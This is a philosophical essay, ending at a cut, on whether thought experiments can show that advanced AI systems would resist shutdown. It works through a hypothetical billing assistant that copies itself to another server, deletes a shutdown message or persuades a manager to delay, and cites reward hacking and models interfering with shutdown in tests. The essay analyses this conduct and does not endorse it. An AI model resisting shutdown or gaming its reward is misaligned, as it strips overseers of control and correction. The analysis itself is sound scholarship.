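# Can Hypothetical Reasoning Tell Us What Advanced AI Systems Would Want and Whether They Would Resist Shutdown?

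## Four kinds of claim about an imagined AI system

Much of the debate over the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Philosophers and computer scientists imagine such a system, give it a task and work out what it would do. In the best-known case, a machine told to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips. In others, an assistant disables its own off switch. People have drawn large conclusions from these cases about what advanced systems would want and whether they would resist shutdown. How well a case supports a conclusion depends on the kind of conclusion, and people often don't distinguish between the kinds.

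Suppose a company gives a capable AI assistant a project that will take several weeks, such as rewriting the firm's billing software. The assistant can read the company's email and run commands on its servers. Halfway through, it comes across a message in which a manager asks the staff to switch it off on Friday, with the work unfinished. At least four claims come out of this scenario:

- A possibility claim: a system in this position could resist.
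- A conditional claim: a system that cared only about finishing the project would resist.
- A likelihood claim: most of the advanced systems that people build will resist.
- A particular claim: this model, the one the company has installed, will resist.

"Resist" refers to shutdown resistance, which is any behaviour that stops people from switching a system off, or delays them, whether the cause is a fear of death or anything else. An assistant that copies itself to another server counts, and so does one that ignores the stop command because of a bug. For now, a goal is whatever a system acts to bring about.

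The scenario is a thought experiment, an imagined case that someone uses to support or test a claim without carrying the case out. Many readers will finish it feeling that the assistant would obviously try to stay on. That is an intuition, a judgement about a case that seems right to a person who has not inferred it from stated reasons. Not all intuitions about AI are alarming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about the risk of AI systems seeking power, says that his gut feeling is comparatively sceptical about doom and that he has come to give it less weight.

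Thought experiments have a respectable record in science. Galileo used one to test the rule that heavier bodies fall faster. He imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If the rule were true, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone alone because it weighs more. This contradiction refutes the rule without an experiment or any knowledge of how many stones exist. Only some claims about AI can be settled this way.

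### What each claim needs

The possibility claim is easy to prove because one example is enough. In an afternoon, a programmer could write a few lines of code that copy a program elsewhere whenever a shutdown notice arrives. Researchers have also recorded AI models interfering with shutdown in staged tests. But proving that resistance is possible shows little about what the assistant would do, because it is also possible for the assistant to read the message, tidy its files and stop.

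A conditional claim covers every system that fits a description, so it needs an argument to support it, and one example isn't enough. For the assistant, the argument is roughly this. The system acts only to get the project finished, and it predicts that the project will stay unfinished if the staff switch it off. It has some way to prevent the shutdown, and it predicts that doing so will harm the project less than the shutdown would. A system that picks whichever action best serves the project will therefore resist.

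The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If a second assistant will take over on Friday and finish the job just as well, the first has no reason to keep running. If the managers would scrap the project at the first sign of trouble, resistance would defeat its own purpose. The word "only" matters too, because a system that also gave weight to its operators' instructions might stop. Some writers extend the argument to many other goals by appealing to instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as staying in operation, serve a wide range of final goals. The result is still a conditional, so it can be true even if nobody ever builds a system that fits the description.

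To reach the likelihood claim, a reader needs a fact that the scenario can't supply, namely how many of the systems people build will fit. Write $R$ for resistance and $C$ for all the premises of the conditional claim taken together. Then

$$P(R) = P(R \mid C)\,P(C) + P(R \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the argument persuades someone that $P(R \mid C)$ is 0.95. If 80% of advanced systems meet the conditions, the first term is 0.76 and most systems will resist. If only 2% meet them, the first term is 0.019. The story about the billing software is the same in both cases. The second term covers resistance from other causes, such as a bug or training that happened to reward staying on. An argument about systems that care only about their project has no bearing on that term.

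In their review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that what matters is whether avoiding shutdown is useful for the goals future systems actually have, though they accept that it may well be useful for a wide variety of goals. Future systems' goals may not be typical of goals in general, because human intentions, technical limits and training materials will probably constrain them. They say proponents should specify more fully which goals are likely, or give clearer reasons for thinking that future goals will be more or less arbitrary. They add that some critics also rely on an imaginary random draw from all possible desires.

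Even a well-supported likelihood claim doesn't settle the particular claim. If three-quarters of advanced systems would resist shutdown, the company still has to find out whether its own system is one of them, and what that system would do with this message on this Friday. So for anyone with only the imagined case to go on, each claim needs more support than the one before. That order can change once the system is available to test. The company could stage the shutdown fifty times on a copy of its network and observe what the system does. It would learn a good deal about this model, at least under those conditions, but very little about advanced systems in general.

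A well-told story makes the gaps easy to miss. Suppose a story begins with a firm on a deadline and an assistant with access to the servers, and ends with the assistant copying itself to a rented machine. Each added detail makes the exact story easier to picture but a little less probable, since one more thing has to happen. The writer never claims that most systems would do this, but the picture is clear and the steps follow from one another, so the reader comes to expect it and forgets the "if" at the start. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in a critical review of research on AI and human extinction, apply the phrase to scenarios of AI catastrophe. The phrase fits, and it would fit just as well if the assistant in the story wrote up its notes and accepted shutdown, and readers concluded that advanced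 AI will be no trouble.

### How developers train an AI agent and give it work

Whether a real assistant would meet the conditions depends partly on how it came to behave as it does. Developers shape current systems through training, not by writing code that specifies what they should care about. They start with a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of document, presumably including stories about machines that refuse to shut down. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers.

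Reinforcement learning comes after that or is mixed in with it. The system attempts a task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers so that behaviour which scored well becomes more common. As Bales and colleagues explain, the designer never specifies how to do the task. The system learns this over many rounds.

This leaves at least two ways for unwanted behaviour to arise. First, the reward may be wrong. Designers trained one system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for in-game points, which seemed sensible, but it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Second, the system may learn too broad a lesson from a good reward. Researchers trained another system to gather virtual apples while avoiding monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which protected it. It kept picking up shields when placed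 somewhere with no monsters. An observer who saw only its behaviour during training could not have told whether it was seeking shields for protection or for their own sake.

Developers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to software that can act. Auto-GPT, an early attempt, gave the chatbot ChatGPT access to the internet and some other tools. Such an agent works in a loop. The model receives a list of available tools and written instructions, usually from both the developer and the user. It produces text that includes a command, such as one to open a file. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the text, and the model produces the next command. The loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it.

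The assistant in the scenario therefore "learns" of its shutdown only in the sense that the manager's message becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next command. Switching the assistant off usually means ending the loop or the program that runs the model. In most current products, the model's adjustable numbers stay fixed while the agent works, so its response to the message depends on its earlier training and the text it is given. Developers can examine and change both, but they cannot find a goal by reading billions of numbers as they could by reading a line of code.

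### Why people reason about systems that do not exist

Nobody can test a system that does not exist. Waiting until it does could be dangerous, though that is roughly what people do for most technologies. Assessors usually measure a risk as the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. If the loss might be the whole of human civilisation and nobody can estimate the probability with confidence, the product could be anywhere between negligible and enormous. Bales and colleagues also mention that a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous once it is in use, in which case testing would not reveal the danger in time. They add that competition between companies, and between governments, may leave little time for caution.

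Carlsmith adds that people's current estimates should be consistent with the estimates they expect to hold later, which follows from elementary probability. Someone who now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% should think it less than 50% likely that they will ever put it at 2%, and no more than 10% likely that they will ever put it at 10%. So a person who calls the danger negligible, but fully expects to feel alarmed once more capable systems arrive, has a reason to raise their estimate now. This requirement doesn't determine the right estimate, and it applies equally to a worried person who expects to calm down.

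Waiting for observations does not remove the need for argument either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* makes this case through a dialogue about a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money. The scheme's spokesperson tells the audience to ignore theories and look at the fact that investors have got back 144% of their money after two years. An epistemologist replies that past payouts and future payouts are different facts, and that only a theory can connect them. An honest fund manager and a fraudster in the early stages would leave the same record. Likewise, a long record of AI models stopping when told to could come from models that will always stop or from models that stop only while little is at stake.

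Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right that the record has to be interpreted. But the epistemologist in his dialogue settles the matter by asking which sort of creature is more common in our world, and for financial fraud there are many past cases to consult. There is no comparable set of highly advanced AI systems. The dialogue shows that theoretical arguments are worth considering, but it does not show that any particular theory about such systems is probable.

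### How much the reasoning has earned

People who trust informal reasoning about AI can point to hazards it identified early. King Midas got exactly what he wished for when everything he touched turned to gold, and in 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm were already describing capable AI systems in similar terms, as granting wishes too literally. The boat that circled for points in 2016 was a small, harmless example of the same failure. Programmers had run into minor versions of the problem well before 2012, so imagination was not the only source of the insight, and the Midas story doesn't show how often such failures would happen or how bad they would be. Still, it described a real type of failure that developers have had to deal with.

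Sceptics think the record is mostly poor. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases, narrowed 233 results to 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers described AI in human terms, as conscious or self-aware. According to one, AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality. That is a bad argument for shutdown resistance, and the conditional claim about the billing assistant doesn't need it, since a system that acts only to finish a project has a reason to stay on whether or not it minds dying. The review is decent evidence about the average quality of the journal literature, but weaker evidence about the best versions of the arguments, because it left out books and blogs, where most of the debate takes place according to the review itself.

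The two camps agree more about what the arguments can establish than their tone suggests. Bareis and colleagues hold that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge how plausible they are. Bales and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the arguments, ask readers to take them as "aiming at plausibility", not at proof or very high probability. Estimates of the risk still differ widely. Some pessimists treat human extinction as the default outcome of advanced AI. Carlsmith in 2022 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%, and others doubt that it is anywhere near that high.

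Part of this is a disagreement about what to do. Someone who thinks the possible harm is vast can treat a rough argument that a system might resist shutdown as reason enough to hold off running it, without being convinced that it will resist. Bareis and colleagues answer that attention is limited, and would rather direct it to how companies and governments use AI now. But much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how often people expect informal reasoning to reach true conclusions about advanced AI. When two people find no fault in any step of the argument about Friday's shutdown, one can start to worry because they think such arguments usually hold up, while the other can barely change their mind because they have seen too many tidy arguments about unfamiliar things turn out wrong.

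## How reliable intuitions are about cases remote from experience

Two people who accept every step of the argument about Friday's shutdown can still disagree about how often such arguments reach true conclusions. One way to make progress is to examine how well people judge other subjects that nobody has experienced. Philosophers have debated this for decades because many of their theories rest on judgements about imagined cases, and psychologists have tested such judgements in experiments. Almost none of this work is about AI, and some of it applies to AI better than the rest.

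### Judging what is possible

In "Modal Epistemology" (1998), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked how people know that something is possible when it has never happened. His main targets were arguments about God and the soul that start from an imagined possibility. One such argument concludes that Anna is not a material thing, because she could have existed even if nothing material had existed, and no material thing could have been immaterial. An opponent can argue that she is material, because she could have existed even if nothing immaterial had existed, and no immaterial thing could have been material. The two claims about how Anna could have existed seem about equally plausible, but they lead to contradictory conclusions. Van Inwagen thinks that arguments of this kind always end in such a stalemate.

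Van Inwagen accepts that people know many everyday facts about what is possible. They know that a table that stood in one place at noon could have stood two feet to the left, and that John F. Kennedy could have died of natural causes. They also know some impossibilities, such as that there can't be a liquid wine bottle. A blog summary of the paper, *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"*, lists six kinds of modal judgement that he accepts. They include logic and mathematics, whatever follows from the fact that something has actually happened, and conclusions that combine such knowledge with scientific facts. He thinks that no modal judgement outside this list amounts to knowledge or even reasonable belief. In his view, for example, nobody can tell whether there could be a three-inch sheet of solid iron that light passes through.

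He compares these judgements to judging distance by eye. People do this well for a tree across a field, but when they once judged the Sun and Moon the same way, they took them to be about as far away as the most distant things on the horizon. The error came from using a reliable skill outside the range where it works, not from poor eyesight, and people didn't notice it because looking at the Moon felt much like looking at a hill.

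Readers of the shutdown story may be in a similar position. Most have years of practice at predicting what a colleague will do after learning that Friday is their last day. Their predictions about the assistant come just as easily and feel the same, but are based only on practice with people.

Van Inwagen's main argument borrows an account of imagination from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. On this account, imagining that a claim is true is evidence that it is possible if the person imagines a world, meaning a complete way things might have been, and takes the claim to be true in that world. Nobody can fill in every detail, but the person has to fill in enough to rule out the alternatives in which the claim is false.

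Suppose someone tries this with transparent iron. They picture a scientist at a Nobel Prize ceremony, thanking those who backed her long search for transparent iron and holding up something that looks like glass. The scene is easy to picture, but it fits a hoax just as well as a discovery. To rule out a hoax, they would have to imagine how the atoms are arranged and why light gets through, in about as much detail as a physicist would need to explain superconductivity. Van Inwagen concludes that people can't meet Yablo's standard for remote cases, so imagining such cases is no evidence of whether they are possible.

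Stories about AI can go wrong in the same way. An author can write "the assistant wanted to survive" as easily as "she held up the transparent iron". The reader probably pictures a screen with alarming messages on it. That picture fits an assistant that acts to keep itself running, one that is continuing a familiar kind of story, or one with a bug in its stop command.

Van Inwagen also offers an explanation for why philosophers overlook the problem. They know that a contradictory description can't be true of anything, and they start to assume that any description without a contradiction must be possible. He compares this to assuming that an island is habitable because a map doesn't mark it as uninhabitable, even though the mapmaker never claimed to have marked every uninhabitable island. He adds a social explanation, which is that philosophers hear their colleagues make confident claims about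 remote possibilities, nobody objects, and everyone becomes more confident. Any community that swaps scenarios runs the same risk, including the one that discusses advanced AI.

### How much of the known world can stay fixed

*Modal Epistemology Made Concrete* defends a version of Yablo's standard and objects that van Inwagen's reasoning would work equally well against everyday claims. Nobody can describe Kennedy's peaceful death down to the last cell either. If missing detail rules out knowledge about iron, it may also rule out knowledge about Kennedy, and then people have hardly any knowledge of unrealised possibilities. Van Inwagen admits that he finds it mysterious how people have the modal knowledge he grants them. In *Notes on van Inwagen on Modal Epistemology*, Vallicella accepts that a person can know something without being able to explain how, but thinks the lack of an explanation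 is some reason to doubt the knowledge.

Hawke (2011) sides with van Inwagen in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*. He develops Yablo's account into a recursive one, which he calls the "safe explanation" theory. A recursive account starts from a basic set of cases and gives a rule for extending it, which is a natural way to move gradually from possibilities about tables and chairs to less familiar ones.

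Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri give the most detailed criticism in *Moderate Modal Skepticism*. They point out that Yablo's account relies on possible worlds, which are states of affairs so specific that they settle every question. It isn't obvious that there are any. Possibilities may always allow further detail, just as time may have no instants, only stretches that always divide into shorter ones. Even if there are possible worlds, it is unclear why anyone would have to know about a whole world before knowing that some small thing is possible, rather than the other way around.

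They prefer the view of Timothy Williamson, who treats judgements of possibility as an extension of ordinary thinking about what would happen if things were different. People do this all the time. If the bus had been late, Anna would have missed her meeting. Williamson starts from an equivalence:

$$\Diamond p \leftrightarrow \neg(p \mathbin{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \bot)$$

A proposition $p$ is possible exactly when it is false that, if $p$ were true, a contradiction would be true. Suppose $p$ is possible. Then anything that would be true if $p$ were true must also be possible. A contradiction isn't possible, so it is false that one would be true if $p$ were. Now suppose $p$ is impossible. Then there is no possible situation in which $p$ holds and a contradiction doesn't. In standard logics of counterfactuals, it follows that a contradiction would be true if $p$ were.

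To find out whether something is possible, a person supposes that it is true and works out what else would be true, keeping as much of what they already know as the supposition allows. If they search thoroughly and find no contradiction, they can judge it possible.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri consider two arguments that this approach also leads to scepticism about remote cases. The first is that evolution only made people good at suppositions close to daily life. They reply that the same reasoning would cast doubt on arithmetic with large numbers, where people's abilities plainly extend beyond what their ancestors needed. The second is that a failed search for a contradiction never proves that there isn't one. They reply that a long record of failed searches can sometimes give knowledge, as when mathematicians try for years to derive a contradiction from a theory without success.

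They think van Inwagen's view is partly right. The further a supposition departs from the actual world, the fewer known facts a person can hold fixed, and the harder it is to work out what would follow. But a strange supposition can still be easy to reason about. A universe containing only two metal spheres orbiting each other is very strange, but people can say a good deal about it because they can keep the actual laws of physics. A universe in which every piece of matter divides into smaller pieces for ever is much harder, since it isn't clear which laws to keep. They conclude that remote possibilities are difficult to know about, but they see no proof that such knowledge is beyond us.

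This seems to me a better guide to AI than van Inwagen's own boundary, with one adjustment.

Van Inwagen and his critics are discussing bare possibility, and shutdown resistance is possible, since a short program can do it. It is harder to establish what a system would do and how many systems would do it, and those forecasts also depend on what can be held fixed. For an imagined advanced system, the laws of physics and the basic facts about computers and networks stay fixed, so a security engineer can say with some confidence what a program with a given password could reach. Most of what people know about motives can't be held fixed, because they learned it from humans and other animals. Knowledge of how training shapes behaviour falls in between, because it comes from real systems but developers may train later ones differently.

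### Rewriting the story as an argument

John Norton, a philosopher of science, offers a way to test an imagined case without first settling how imagination works. In *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2004), he holds that a thought experiment is an argument presented as an imagined scene, and that it can be trusted only as far as the argument it can be rewritten as. The colourful details add no support, so a careful reader should be able to drop them.

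Galileo's falling stones show how this works. Written out, his argument has three premises:

1. Heavier bodies fall faster.
2. If a slow body is tied to a fast one, the pair falls at a speed between the two.
3. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone.

Together the premises lead to a contradiction, and Galileo blames the first.

Galileo also concluded that all bodies fall equally fast, but the contradiction alone doesn't show this. The argument needs another premise, such as that speed depends only on weight. If two one-kilogram stones are tied together, then by premise 2 the pair falls exactly as fast as either stone, so a two-kilogram body falls as fast as a one-kilogram body. The same holds when a third stone is added. If we also assume that a tiny change in weight never causes a jump in speed, we can repeat this step to show that every weight falls at the same speed.

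The extra premise is false in air, where a crumpled sheet of paper lands before a flat one of the same weight. In a vacuum, shape doesn't affect the fall, and the conclusion holds. Someone with no experience of air could not discover this difference by picturing stones. Rewriting the story shows where the argument depends on that experience.

Some philosophers think that Norton leaves something out. James Robert Brown, in *The Laboratory of the Mind* (1991), argues that in a few cases, including Galileo's, the mind grasps a law of nature directly, without inferring it from premises or observing anything new. Tamar Gendler, in a 1998 paper on Galileo's case, argues more modestly that imagining the case provides part of the justification for its conclusion. A determined follower of Aristotle could avoid the written argument's conclusion, for instance by denying that two stones tied together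 count as one body with one natural speed, but that denial looks absurd once a person pictures the stones and the string.

People can have a strong sense of grasping a law that turns out to be false, and Brown needs some way to distinguish these cases from real insight. Gendler's view is harder to dismiss. But if picturing the stones helps, this is presumably because people have handled stones and string since childhood and know more about them than they can put into words. Nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI systems, so even if she is right about Galileo, her view gives little support to intuitions about them.

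Readers can apply Norton's test to the billing assistant themselves, because the premises are already written out. If the conclusion seems less certain as an explicit argument than it did in the story, some of the earlier certainty came from the story.

### Experiments on judgements about cases

Norton's test still relies partly on intuitions, because people have to judge whether each premise is true. Since about 2000, experimental philosophers have studied how steady such judgements are by asking large numbers of people about philosophers' cases.

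In a much-discussed case from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, Mr Truetemp has a device in his head, which he knows nothing about, that makes all his beliefs about the temperature correct. He believes that it is 71 degrees, and it is. According to one theory, knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, so he knows the temperature. Lehrer judged that he doesn't, and took this as evidence against the theory.

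Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, gave a version of the case to a little over 200 students, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that he knows. The average was 2.8 among students who read the case first. It was 2.4 among those who had just read about a clear case of knowledge, in which a chemistry professor had learned from a journal that mixing two cleaning products produces a poisonous gas. Among those who had just read about a man whose "special feeling" about a coin toss happened to be right, it was 3.2. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers can't rely on such intuitions as evidence.

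The finding hasn't held up well, and the Truetemp case is now poor evidence that intuitions shift with context. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to repeat it. Other researchers later ran the three main conditions with 1,626 people and got nearly identical averages of 3.6, 3.5 and 3.5. When they asked for a yes or no, 39% said that Truetemp knows when the case came alone, and 57% said so when it followed the coin toss. But the difference was much smaller, and not statistically significant, when they used wording closer to Lehrer's own.

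By contrast, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to resist this effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts in a way that kills one.

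In the "Switch" version, a person diverts the boxcar onto a side track. In "Push", they shove a hiker into its path, and in "Drop", they pull a lever that drops someone into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

| Case | Average when read first | Average when read second | Size of the difference ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
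| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

The last column gives the difference between the averages as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. People who read about diverting the boxcar first rated it fairly good, while people who had just read about someone dying in its path rated it a full point lower.

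The order of the cases shifted philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. This was true even of philosophers who said they were experts on exactly these cases, and of those who said they already had a settled opinion. Half the participants were told to reflect, consider other versions of the case and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much.

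Wording made an even larger difference. In one case, a disease threatened 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the question described how many would be saved, and 79% did when it described how many would die. Some psychologists defend such answers because "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people's answers also changed depending on whether a question came first or second, which shouldn't have happened if this reading explained the answers.

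One of the more worrying results from 2012 did not replicate in 2015. In the 2012 study, philosophers who read the cases in a certain order were also more likely to endorse a general moral principle that fitted their verdicts. In 2015, the endorsement rates for the two orders were 59% and 62%, which is no real difference. General principles may be steadier than verdicts on single cases, though the other 2015 results on principles were mixed.

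These were moral judgements, and a forecast of what an AI system will do is a different kind of judgement. An experimenter could easily test whether wording affects forecasts too, by describing the billing assistant to half the participants as "finishing its backup before it stops" and to the rest as "delaying its own shutdown", then asking each group how dangerous the system is. The results with philosophers suggest that the answers could differ a good deal, and that expertise might not reduce the difference.

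### Unusual cases and shared mistakes

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery draws on experiments of this kind to argue that philosophers should mostly suspend judgement about the unusual cases they often use. Many of these cases separate features that occur together in ordinary life. People who are right about the temperature every time normally have some reason for their belief, but Mr Truetemp has none. People who violently shove a stranger are normally not trying to save five lives. We develop our everyday judgement in situations where such features occur together, so we have had no chance to learn which of them matters when one is present without the other.

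Imagined AI systems fit his description closely. Until recently, anyone who could hold a fluent conversation was also a living creature that needed food, felt pain and wanted to go on living. An advanced assistant can converse fluently but has no body and had no childhood. People's intuitions about what must accompany fluent speech are therefore a poor guide to which of the other features it has. This applies equally to the feeling that the assistant must want to live and the feeling that it is only a tool.

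Joshua Knobe, a founder of experimental philosophy, thinks the field's early findings gave the wrong impression. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe, 2021) reviews two decades of studies and finds that people's answers vary much less than researchers had expected. One team examined 14 cases in which others had suspected a difference between men and women, and found a difference in only one. In a large international study of free will, 47% of participants said people could be free in a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens and 53% said they couldn't, with much the same split in every region.

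Knobe allows for exceptions. People from Western and Asian cultures differ on a well-known case about what a name refers to, though later studies found a much smaller difference than the first one did. His claim is about how different people, or people in different situations, answer exactly the same question, so it doesn't cover every effect of wording. He counts those effects as inconsistencies, which may themselves be stable.

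His evidence weakens the charge that intuitions depend on who is asked and what mood they are in, but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that intuitions are accurate. If humanity is split about evenly on free will, about half of people are wrong. An intuition that everyone shares can also be wrong, as when everyone who looked up at the Moon saw it as nearby. If surveys found that people everywhere expect an advanced AI system to resist shutdown, the reason could be that they have all noticed something true or that they all picture the system as a person.

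Knobe also writes that he would have expected a large effect in every experiment he reviews on this point, but there wasn't one. His intuitions were wrong even though he is an expert on these experiments and has a lifetime of first-hand experience with their subject, the human mind.

### Why a detailed forecast feels likely

In an earlier study, Knobe and Shaun Nichols described a universe in which earlier events fix everything that happens. Most people said nobody there could be fully responsible for their actions. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his wife and children, and most of them said he was fully responsible. People answered differently about a specific, named person than about the abstract question, although earlier events fix Bill's actions too.

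Detail also affects judgements of probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations that year. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. But the average estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension.

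Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. They argued that people judge how probable a story is by how coherent it is. An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for the break in relations, so the longer story makes more sense even though it is less likely.

The mistake became less common when the question was about counts. When participants were asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, about two-thirds gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only a quarter did. Thinking of a definite group makes it easier to see that one set is part of the other. There is no such group to count for advanced AI, but a reader can imagine 100 companies that install the same assistant and ask in how many of them each step of a scenario occurs.

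Take a full version of the billing story. The assistant opens the manager's message, understands that it is the system in question, and predicts that nobody else will finish the job. It finds a server it could copy itself to and judges that the copying is worth the trouble. The copy works, and nobody notices in time. That makes seven steps. If each has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened, then the whole story has a probability of

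$$0.8^7 \approx 0.21.$$

Although each step was likely, the whole story probably won't happen. A reader who judges it by its weakest step would put its probability at 0.8.

Multiplying probabilities in this way can also mislead. A forecaster can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability, an error Yudkowsky has called the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave each about even odds and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that this estimate was wrong, but the stages were closely connected, and a candidate who had survived the first four would have had a much better chance of surviving the fifth.

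The same can happen with the assistant. A system capable enough to understand the message and find a server is probably capable enough to make the copy work, so the later probabilities should perhaps be higher than 0.8. The result is very sensitive to these probabilities, and seven steps at 0.95 each would give 0.70.

The figure of 0.21 is also the probability of one particular story, and resistance can take other routes. The assistant might delete the message, or persuade the manager to wait until Monday. Suppose there are three routes, each with a probability of 0.21, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them happens is

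$$1 - (1 - 0.21)^3 \approx 0.51.$$

Assuming that the three routes are independent makes the total too high, because all three need the assistant to read the message. If the routes share only that step, the total is about 0.48. If they also share the judgement that resistance is worthwhile, which seems likely, it is lower still. A long chain of steps is therefore a good reason to doubt the exact story but only a weak reason to doubt the general outcome, unless someone has checked for other ways to reach it.

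### When expert intuition deserves trust

If ordinary intuition is doubtful here, we might turn to experts, but psychologists used to disagree about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying mistakes in judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions quickly without being able to say how. The two worked together for several years to find out where they differed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed.

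In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the person needs long practice, with feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions, and some can tell that a baby is developing an infection before blood tests show it. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't meet them, however experienced they are. An environment can meet the first condition even if it involves a lot of luck. Good poker players learn from experience because the odds stay the same from one night to the next.

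Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence does not show an intuition is reliable, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the conditions for reliability hold. They add that a professional may be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, without noticing where their skill ends.

Feedback can also mislead. A doctor in the early twentieth century is said to have been unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true. An AI tester could make a milder form of this mistake by rewriting a shutdown scenario until the model resists, then treating the result as evidence for the original hunch.

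Some judgements about AI meet both conditions fairly well. A programmer who works with a coding assistant every day can often predict whether it will manage a task, and finds out within minutes whether the prediction was right. Engineers who have watched many training runs can learn to recognise one that is about to fail. This skill goes out of date when developers release a new model, which they now do several times a year, but people get enough feedback to update it.

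A person who runs hundreds of staged shutdowns could probably develop an intuition for how current models respond. But they would get quick feedback on staged shutdowns and much less on real ones, so they would mainly be learning to predict how models behave in tests.

No one has practice judging what a system far more capable than today's would do if it learned that its operators planned to switch it off. Years of work in machine learning don't provide that practice, because none of that work involved such a system. Carlsmith gives his sceptical gut feeling less weight than he once did, which is reasonable given this lack of practice, and an alarmed gut feeling should get less weight for the same reason.

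The conditions can also be applied one premise at a time. A security engineer, who has seen many networks and break-ins, can judge whether the billing assistant could copy itself to another server. The company could test whether the assistant would expect a second assistant to finish the work. But no expert has had feedback on the premise that a future system will care only about finishing its project, and the argument depends on that premise.

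## What imagined cases show about the goals of AI systems

The premise that a future system will care only about its project is a claim about that system's goal. Up to now, a goal has simply been whatever a system acts to bring about. But people who say that a system has a certain goal can mean at least three things:

- A stipulated goal is part of the description of an imagined system. If an author writes that a machine wants only paperclips, then it does, and no observation could show otherwise.
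- A predictive goal is one that an observer attributes to a system because this gives the best predictions of its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the "intentional stance". Most people who play against a chess program predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by reading its code.
- An internal goal is a state inside the system that represents some outcome and causes the system to act as it does.

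Nobody can stipulate the goals of the assistant that the company has already installed. The company's staff can watch what it does, and researchers can try to examine its internal workings, which they have practised on models in which they planted a goal themselves. The two methods may lead to different conclusions.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope describe a case of this in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate several plans for an operation. A second program, trained on past cases, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. An engineer who examined the system would find a component that estimates lawsuit risk and determines which plan the system picks, so its internal goal seems to be avoiding lawsuits.

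With ten plans to choose from, though, the best prediction is ordinary surgery with a little extra caution, since the language model will propose little else. With a billion plans, the system would probably find one that exploits flaws in the scoring, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope doubt that it would ever blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits. The scoring program learned only which features separated safe plans from risky ones in old records, and blackmail is not one of the features of a safe plan.

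This example suits their argument well because the scoring program can't predict a plan's consequences. A system that predicted consequences accurately and searched widely enough might find the blackmail plan after all. Still, an engineer who finds a part that measures lawsuit risk doesn't yet know what the whole system will do.

### The paperclip maximiser

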